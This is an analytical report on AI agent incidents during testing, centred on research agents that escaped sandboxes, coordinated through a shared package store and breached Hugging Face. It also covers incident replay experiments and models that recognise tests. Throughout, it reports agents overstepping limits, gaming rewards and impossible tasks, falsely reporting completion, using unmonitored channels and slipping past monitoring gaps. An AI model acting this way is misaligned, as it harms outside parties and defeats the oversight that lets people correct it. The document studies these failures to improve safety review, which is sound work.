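This doesn't prove that the impossibility caused the behaviour. Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable but very hard, and agents that spent longer on a task had more time to discover the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The research model's training had also made it especially persistent.

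Training had also rewarded some of the wrong methods. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent gained full control of the computer, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later searched old training records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. It also found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels.

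The remaining conditions are the shared store, the missing safeguards, the limited monitoring and the weak response to warnings. OpenAI used AI to monitor its coding agents' reasoning, but largely excluded research work such as these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Much of this relies on what OpenAI has said. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at the company, relied heavily on an AI model to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had agreed not to assess the safeguards, the training or the company's response. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information. It also asked them to consider whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. They concluded that it had, which might shift some of the blame. Still, OpenAI's account of its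 own mistakes is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe.

### What earlier documents had listed

The table compares the seven conditions with work published before July 2026. The structured analyses are the December 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues and the June 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues. An earlier STPA analysis by Mylius focused on the loss of proprietary information, so it is less relevant here.

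The last column covers OpenAI's March 2026 post about monitoring its coding agents and Anthropic's April 2026 risk report and system card (a company's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, as Carlucci and colleagues describe them. It also covers METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

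"Unclear" means there is no obvious match. Someone may still have thought of the condition, since Carlucci and colleagues alone considered about 250 scenarios.

| Enabling condition | Structured analyses before July 2026 | Expert reports and company documents before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had tasks they could not solve | Unclear | Partly. METR (May 2026) had recorded agents faking results, though not necessarily for this reason |
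| Training rewarded agents for going outside the limits of a task | Partly. Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) assumed that agents sometimes get around restrictions, whatever the reason | Partly. Anthropic (April 2026) and METR (May 2026) described agents doing so |
| A persistent model worked for days | Yes. Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) noted that agents on runs of hours or days act faster than people can intervene | Partly. Anthropic (April 2026) said that staff often gave its model tasks lasting hours or days |
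| Many agents shared a service and used it to communicate | Partly. Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) set systems with several agents aside; Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) mentioned parallel agents but modelled one | Yes, in outline. OpenAI (March 2026) looked for agents calling other copies of the same model to bypass restrictions; Anthropic (April 2026) expected models to find unmonitored channels |
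| The tests ran without the safeguards used in public products | In general terms. Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) listed safeguards that don't match the model's abilities | Unclear |
| Monitoring largely left out research work | In general terms. Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) warned of incomplete monitoring | Partly. OpenAI (March 2026) reported monitoring nearly all internal coding work and acknowledged gaps |
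| Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests for good | Partly. Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) described orders to stop an agent that come too late | Partly. Anthropic (April 2026) said it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models |

Nearly every condition had some precedent, but many of the matches are loose. For example, an entry about safeguards that don't match a model's abilities would fit many incidents. The match for the late order to stop is also weaker than it looks. Carlucci and colleagues highlighted slow procedures and late information, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had the information on 27 June and decided the run could continue.

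The most specific match is from Anthropic, which conceded in its risk report that "models will discover unmonitored channels". Anthropic was writing about its own agents, but a reader at OpenAI could have asked which services OpenAI's agents shared and whether anyone was monitoring those services.

A review should also have asked what OpenAI's monitoring figure left out. The March post reported that monitoring covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The ExploitGym runs were not coding work in that sense, so the figure could be accurate without including them. As with Anthropic's contractor platforms, the gap was in an activity the company wasn't counting.

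The table doesn't show that either approach is clearly better. The company documents came closer on communication between agents, while the structured analyses covered authority and delay more fully. The columns also aren't independent, because Carlucci and colleagues built their model of an AI company partly from the documents in the last column. None of these works seems to have combined the conditions into an attack on an outsider.

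### One agent on the diagram

The central feature of the breach was at or beyond the edge of both structured analyses' scope. Barrett and colleagues set aside systems with several agents, and Carlucci and colleagues included only one agent in their STPA and FRAM models. An appendix to their STECA analysis does list a research setup in which parallel agents in separate sandboxes share findings and code, but the company designed that sharing.

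The study also defined its losses from the developer's point of view and treated society as a separate, higher level, so harm to a company like Hugging Face was not its focus. These were reasonable ways to keep an exploratory study manageable, and both papers state their limits. But a company that had adopted either analysis unchanged would have had little reason to consider what a thousand agents might do to third parties.

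The number of agents matters even if each one behaves well almost all the time. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would find a way out of its sandbox. A reviewer who considers one agent would put the risk at 0.01%. If the company runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is:

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

These numbers are invented, except for the rough scale of OpenAI's tests. On average, two agents would escape. The company would have only those two to deal with unless the agents can communicate, in which case the two can pass the method to all the rest.

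By the same arithmetic, better-behaved models offer only limited reassurance. OpenAI reports that in later tests, the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could make the research model or related models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that reduced each agent's chance of escaping from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape among 20,000 agents would still be 86%.

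An analyst could easily add more agents to an STPA diagram, but would find it harder to know where to draw the arrows between them. Analysts normally draw the control structure that the designers intended, and OpenAI intended no communication between these agents. The analyst would have to check, for every service the agents shared, whether one agent could leave something there for another to find. An agent could do this in a package store that lets users create entries, and possibly in a log, a cache or a job queue.

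### Starting from harm to an outsider

Suppose that in June 2026 a team at OpenAI had started from the outcome "our evaluation harms an outsider" and worked backwards. The test could damage another company's systems only if an agent had some reason to act outside the test, could reach those systems, and was not stopped in time. The team could then have examined each of these conditions.

A reviewer who asked what the agents could reach would have been led to the package store, one of the few things outside the sandbox that they could use. Asking who would notice would have led to the gap in monitoring, which the monitoring team could have confirmed in one conversation. Asking who would stop the test would have led to the on-call staff and what they had been told to treat as serious. It is less obvious why an agent would leave the test, but the training records from May already included agents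 that went looking for files they could not get.

Drawing the feedback arrows might also have shown that agents apparently had no easy way to report a broken task. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking or cheating, and found only three to six. None alerted anyone, partly because they saw no obvious way to or didn't regard it as their task. A button marked "this task is impossible" would have given OpenAI a list of broken tasks and the agents another way to finish, though it would not have stopped every agent from cheating.

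Blocking one branch would have been enough, so the team would not have needed to predict the whole chain of events. If OpenAI is right about its current monitoring, a team that found only the monitoring gap, and persuaded the company to close it and act on the alerts, could have prevented the breach without imagining a message board.

This case for the method has weaknesses. Nobody is known to have published such an analysis of a cyber evaluation before July 2026, although companies may have done some privately. The questions above were chosen with the outcome already known, so they lead directly to the known conditions. A real team would have followed dozens of other connections, most of which turned out not to matter, and might have run out of time before reaching the store.

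Some features of the breach would have been very hard to guess, including the agents' mistaken idea of the scorer and the fact that many agents spoiled their own chances to run experiments for the others. OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". One of the outside investigators, who studies AI misbehaviour for a living, titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That surprise is some evidence that the breach was hard to foresee, though a person can expect something of the kind and still be surprised by its scale.

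A competent team with access to OpenAI's staff would probably have found several of the conditions, but probably wouldn't have described the breach itself. It is less certain that the findings would have changed anything. By 5 July, OpenAI had stronger evidence than any imagined scenario could provide, including that agents had taken over one of its own services, yet it restarted the tests two days later. A team's list might have helped most if it had led to a rule agreed in advance, such as stopping all runs at the first sign that isolated agents were communicating.

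OpenAI has since adopted something similar. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule removes some of the judgement that went wrong on 27 June, but only for behaviour the monitoring flags.

### Other tests that got out of hand

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, harmed outsiders. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package Mythos 5 had produced ran on 15 systems.

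The Anthropic breaches call for a different kind of review from the OpenAI breach. OpenAI's agents overcame controls that the company believed would hold, and several conditions had to combine. At Anthropic, the environments were set up wrongly. An engineer with a checklist might have caught that by testing whether each sandbox could reach the internet, without a fault tree or a theory of the agents' goals. But someone still has to think the check is worth doing before every test, and a team whose analysis starts from the outcome "our evaluation harms an outsider" has a reason to insist on it.

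The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also published an incident report on its own cyber tests. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Such actions need not harm anyone, and the institute's tests were not the same as OpenAI's. But the figure suggests that a modest trial can reveal this kind of behaviour. If 8.2% of runs contain an unsanctioned action and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 runs is:

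1 − 0.918⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99

A person or a reliable program has to read the records of those runs. A small trial would also be much less likely to reveal what agents do in large numbers. Tens of thousands of agents on a shared service will probably find each other's notes, which fifty agents given different tasks may never do.

US agencies defined a "control incident" in October 2026, which may make events like these easier to count and compare across companies.

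### When the review has to begin

In these cases testing caused the damage, although pre-deployment reviewers normally treat it as the safe stage, when a company gathers evidence about a model before letting it affect anyone. Reviewers who waited to advise on a release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, and they would never have reviewed the research model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

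The EU code and SB 53 may not cover this stage. The code requires companies to identify risks only by the time a model goes on the market. SB 53 also covers extensive use inside the company, but a few days of testing by a small research group may not count. A company could comply with both and still run its most dangerous experiments before any formal review.

Reviewing a model just before its evaluations would also have been too late. OpenAI's records show agents writing unexpected files to the package store on 20 April, and the 8 May attempt to reach the internet took place during training. The important date for hazard identification is when a model first gets tools that connect, even indirectly, to something the company doesn't want it to change.

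For training runs, as for releases, a company could analyse the environment once and revisit the analysis only when it changes the model, the shared services, the safeguards or the number of agents. Most of the questions are about the environment, so reviewers can answer them before the model exists. For example, they can find out what a sandbox connects to, who receives an alert at night and whether that person may stop a run.

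Cyber tests might also need a stricter review than public products, the reverse of the usual practice. Companies tend to reserve their fullest safeguards for public products, where a customer could be harmed, and remove some of them in cyber tests to measure a model's full ability to attack computer systems. The measurement requires this, but it leaves containment entirely to the sandbox and the people watching it. Such a test therefore needs stronger containment than the product that may follow it, and a separate decision, before the first agent starts, that the containment is good enough.

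## Testing suspected causes: incidents replayed with and without the hazard

The reports on the Hugging Face breach list several conditions that came before the attack, such as impossible tasks and a shared package store. Nobody could repeat the events of July without those conditions to see whether the attack would still have happened. Any condition that an analyst traces back from an incident is therefore a hypothesis about its cause, and it can be wrong even when it sounds convincing.

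Reviewers can test a suspected cause by building a copy of the situation and running agents in it many times, with and without the suspected condition. If 30 of 100 runs end in harm with the condition and 5 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 25 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect probably lies between about 15 and 35 points. The five harmful runs without the condition show that removing it would not prevent the harm entirely.

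*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) applied this design to 96 reported incidents. In its system, ROGUE-AI, AI agents find reports, check them against more detailed sources and build copies of the incidents, while ordinary code determines whether harm occurred. Of 253 incident records, 76 needed a correction and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an agent was said to have deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed the deletion on human error.

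### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In ROGUE-AI's copy of the Replit incident, a user asks an agent working under a code freeze to repair a broken search. The project's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes all 1,206 records. The matched control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Agents built on five current models wiped the records in about half the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

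Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid test:

- The hazard is reachable. A deliberately reckless program must be able to cause the harm, since otherwise every agent would look safe.
- The harm needs the hazard. The same reckless program must cause no harm in the control.
- The two versions differ only in the hazard. Code compares their files, tools and prompts.
- An agent that does the task normally will meet the hazard, with no stronger push than the report describes. A model from a different company from the builder's checks this.
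- Everything in the copy comes from the report or its primary sources, with neutral defaults for missing details. A copy that adds a rule, a hint or extra pressure fails.

The first three make the difference in harm rates a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the copy. The last two determine whether the result applies to the original incident.

The second condition makes the comparison less informative. If nothing an agent does can cause harm in the control, the control rate should be zero, and the measured effect is just the rate of harm in runs with the hazard. (The invented example above, with five harmful control runs, would fail this condition.) The control still helps catch faults in the copy, but we already know that an agent can't wipe a database it can't reach. The more useful result is how often an agent doing an ordinary task causes the harm when it can.

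The Replit copy also shows that the last condition is hard to satisfy. Lemkin's agent said that it had run a command to change the database's structure because the database looked empty. In the copy, the agent runs a test that wipes the database, which is a different branch of the earlier fault tree. The experiment is therefore evidence that the shared database is a hazard for current agents, but it doesn't show that the original agent deleted the data this way.

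### What the five models did

The table shows the share of runs that ended in harm across all 108 copies, some of which rebuild the same incident in different ways. The last two columns cover some of the copies with the hazard.

| Model | Control | With the hazard | With the hazard, no attacker | With the hazard, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 18% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
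| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 19% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 33% | 29% | 28% |

All five models caused more harm when there was no attacker than when somebody had hidden instructions in the material they read. This matches Wang and colleagues' incident catalogue, in which 62 of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in real use had no attacker. A company that tests its agent only against attacks would miss most of this harm.

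Each model generally ran each version only three times, too few to judge a copy from one model's runs. Even if the hazard made no difference, three harmful runs out of six would all fall in the hazard group one time in 20. Wang and colleagues pooled the results across models and found that 32 copies supported the reported cause. Another 23 produced some harm but too little to rule out chance, 51 produced no harm, and two had no control.

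ROGUE-AI's main claim is that it reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 copies. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced it in 57 copies, or 53%. The 89% also includes 23 copies in which only older or weaker models caused the harm, and 16 that worked after changes such as giving the agent more turns. Repeated attempts to make a copy work also make it more likely that the harm appears by chance, although each control received the same changes.

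Whether a copy ended in harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. Differences between copies accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for 2%. This is a good reason for reviewers to examine an agent's surroundings as carefully as the agent. One exception is GPT-5.6-luna, which never wiped the Replit records, even in 60 further runs.

The rebuilding step is less reliable, because two builders working from the same report can produce different results, as the hospital teams did. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the old and new versions agreed for only six of them on whether the incident would repeat.

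Wang and colleagues also tested why the agents took the harmful step. For each model, they chose copies in which it had caused harm in at least two of three runs, then changed one thing at a time. When they repeated the rule in the user's message, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", reduced this to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. With a neutral note of the same length, the rate was 83% or more. Because the test used only cases where the models reliably failed, the rules may work better in other cases, and Lemkin's impression that capital letters helped could still be right. But a company can write a warning that names the hazard only if somebody has already identified it.

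### Seventy agents and a message board

ROGUE-AI also provides the first experimental evidence on one suspected cause of the Hugging Face breach. Wang and colleagues ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because they lacked their decryption key, which a note said had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in a configuration file listed a message board that nobody had told them to use.

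Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request on the board, the first within about a minute of the start. When the line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Across all the runs, none of the 233 agents with a key opened the board.

This supports the idea that agents look for each other when they can't finish a task. However, a note that another agent has the missing key is a stronger reason to send a message than an impossible task alone. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted, though that run also included a mention of scoring, which may have encouraged them. The experiment stops at the message board because an offline copy could not include the flaws in OpenAI's systems that let agents escape.

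### Where the hypotheses come from

A tester needs a suspected cause before building a control. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three classes to search:

- System factors are choices in the agent's development, such as its training data, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors are conditions of a particular use, such as a vague request, excessive access or a malicious web page.
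- Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent does with its inputs: it overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good choice badly.

For the Replit deletion, the shared database is a contextual factor and the mistaken belief that it was empty is a cognitive error. These classes suggest causes to investigate, much like Barrett and colleagues' table for STPA, but each hypothesis still needs evidence. In the EchoLeak case, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the email's instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures need different fixes. To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, system documentation and tool details.

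Public records seldom contain that much detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The level of tool access is unknown in every record, and 390 records have no information about whether a safeguard worked. An investigator can learn from the registry that agents have deleted files when no attacker was involved, but usually not what would have prevented this.

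The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, and found that every InjecAgent case began with an attacker's instruction.

These records can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The share of records with real harm also depends on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, it is 24%, but it rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how people see the problem.

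### What the incident records leave out

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations to see whether they contained enough information to estimate how risk builds up. In the paper's model, an agent makes repeated attempts at a task. On each attempt, it completes the task, stops safely, escapes its permitted scope or goes on to try again.

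An invented example shows why stopping matters. Suppose a task is impossible and the agent has a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt. If it never gives up, its chance of escaping within 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Now suppose it also has a 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt. One in five of the runs that end will then end in an escape, and almost all will have ended by the hundredth attempt:

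(0.01 ÷ 0.05) × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.20

The risk falls by two-thirds, although each escape attempt is as likely to succeed as before. A report that gives only the number of escapes does not show that the success rate per attempt is unchanged.

Bouke found five common omissions. Nine of the 22 incident reports didn't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Five of the reports didn't mention stopping, and 58 of the 102 evaluations did not record it. The evaluations counted attempts in 17 different units, and 79 did not separate running out of attempts from ordinary failure. Most did not distinguish a blocked attempt from a successful one. Finally, most reports of incidents during evaluations left out when anyone detected the problem.

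Counting blocked attempts can change the results considerably. In one study that Bouke cites, an agent tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). Counting only the successes would understate the risk to another customer, whose safeguards might not block the action.

Late detection matters because the evidence may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI didn't detect it until 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI may keep the logs of its own tests for longer, but with a 30-day limit, the evidence would have been deleted before OpenAI detected the incident.

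The audit also gives some support for letting an agent report a broken task. In ImpossibleBench, a test with deliberately contradictory tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, but in 9% when it could flag the task for a person. The option has to work, though. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a test, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

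Some of Bouke's counts are uncertain. Two readers agreed in only 55% of the incidents on whether a task was possible. They disagreed mostly because one inferred an answer and the other marked it as unknown. Bouke also chose questions that suit his own model. Even so, an investigator could easily collect most of the missing facts just after an incident.

### Twenty researchers without a list

All these methods start with something that has already happened or that somebody has imagined. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) was more open-ended. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents in any way they liked. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email accounts, long-term memory, a shell and access to a chat server.

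Across 11 documented cases, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, wasted computing resources in loops and passed unsafe practices to each other. To protect a secret, one agent disabled its own email program because it had no tool for deleting emails, but the underlying information remained accessible. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Similarly, Replit's agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

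An analyst drawing a fault tree for "the agent reveals a secret" probably wouldn't include an agent that cuts off its own email and leaves the secret in place. Open-ended testing is good at finding such surprises because one example proves that a failure can happen. Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

The study has no matched controls and doesn't measure how often the failures occur. The agents had few restrictions, their software was unreliable, and people started most of the agents' actions, so a better-protected product might behave differently. No second team applied STPA or a fault tree to the same agents, so the study doesn't show how many of the 11 cases a structured search could find. The natural next step would be to rebuild each case with one suspected cause removed, as ROGUE-AI does with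 public incidents.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

For catastrophes, a tester would hope to see no harmful runs at all. Suppose the true chance of harm is p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1%. An agent that caused harm in just under 1% of its tasks would do so almost 1,000 times in 100,000 tasks. A tester would need about three million runs without harm to show that the rate is below one in a million. For the 51 copies in which Wang and colleagues' main runs produced no harm, the upper bounds are still 11% to 20%.

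Testing a suspected hazard directly can reduce the number of runs enormously. Suppose an agent causes a disaster in 30% of the runs where it meets a certain hazard, but only one real task in 10,000 contains it. The overall rate is 3 in 100,000, so 300 ordinary runs would almost certainly be clean. With the hazard present every time, the chance of seeing the problem in just ten runs is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

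The best argument for backward analysis before deployment is probably that it can identify which hazard to include in the test. Someone still has to think of the right hazard and separately estimate how often it occurs in real use.

Some harms are also too dangerous to stage, such as an agent releasing a pathogen or taking permanent control of a company's systems. Testers can use a harmless imitation or test only an early step, as Wang and colleagues did with the message board. But if they test only an early step, they have to judge the later ones without testing them, and if they use an imitation, the agent may find it easier to recognise.

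### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and agent tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, so models released since may do better still.

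These figures measure what models can do when asked, but models may not consider the question during a task. *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark of robot control, searched models' visible reasoning on hazardous tasks for suspicion of being tested. It found this suspicion in 19% of episodes where the model answered once and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since tasks that look artificial may also be easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer to the test might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

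Other evidence is just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little effect on their answers. The paper also warns that counting how often models mention being tested may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

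A matched control doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test, because both versions are tests. If models are more careful when they recognize one, ROGUE-AI's harm rates are too low, and the copies in which no harm occurred are the least trustworthy results. The rates could also be too high because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

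If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, reviewers may be able to correct for this by altering its internal activity during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it would with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers often lack.
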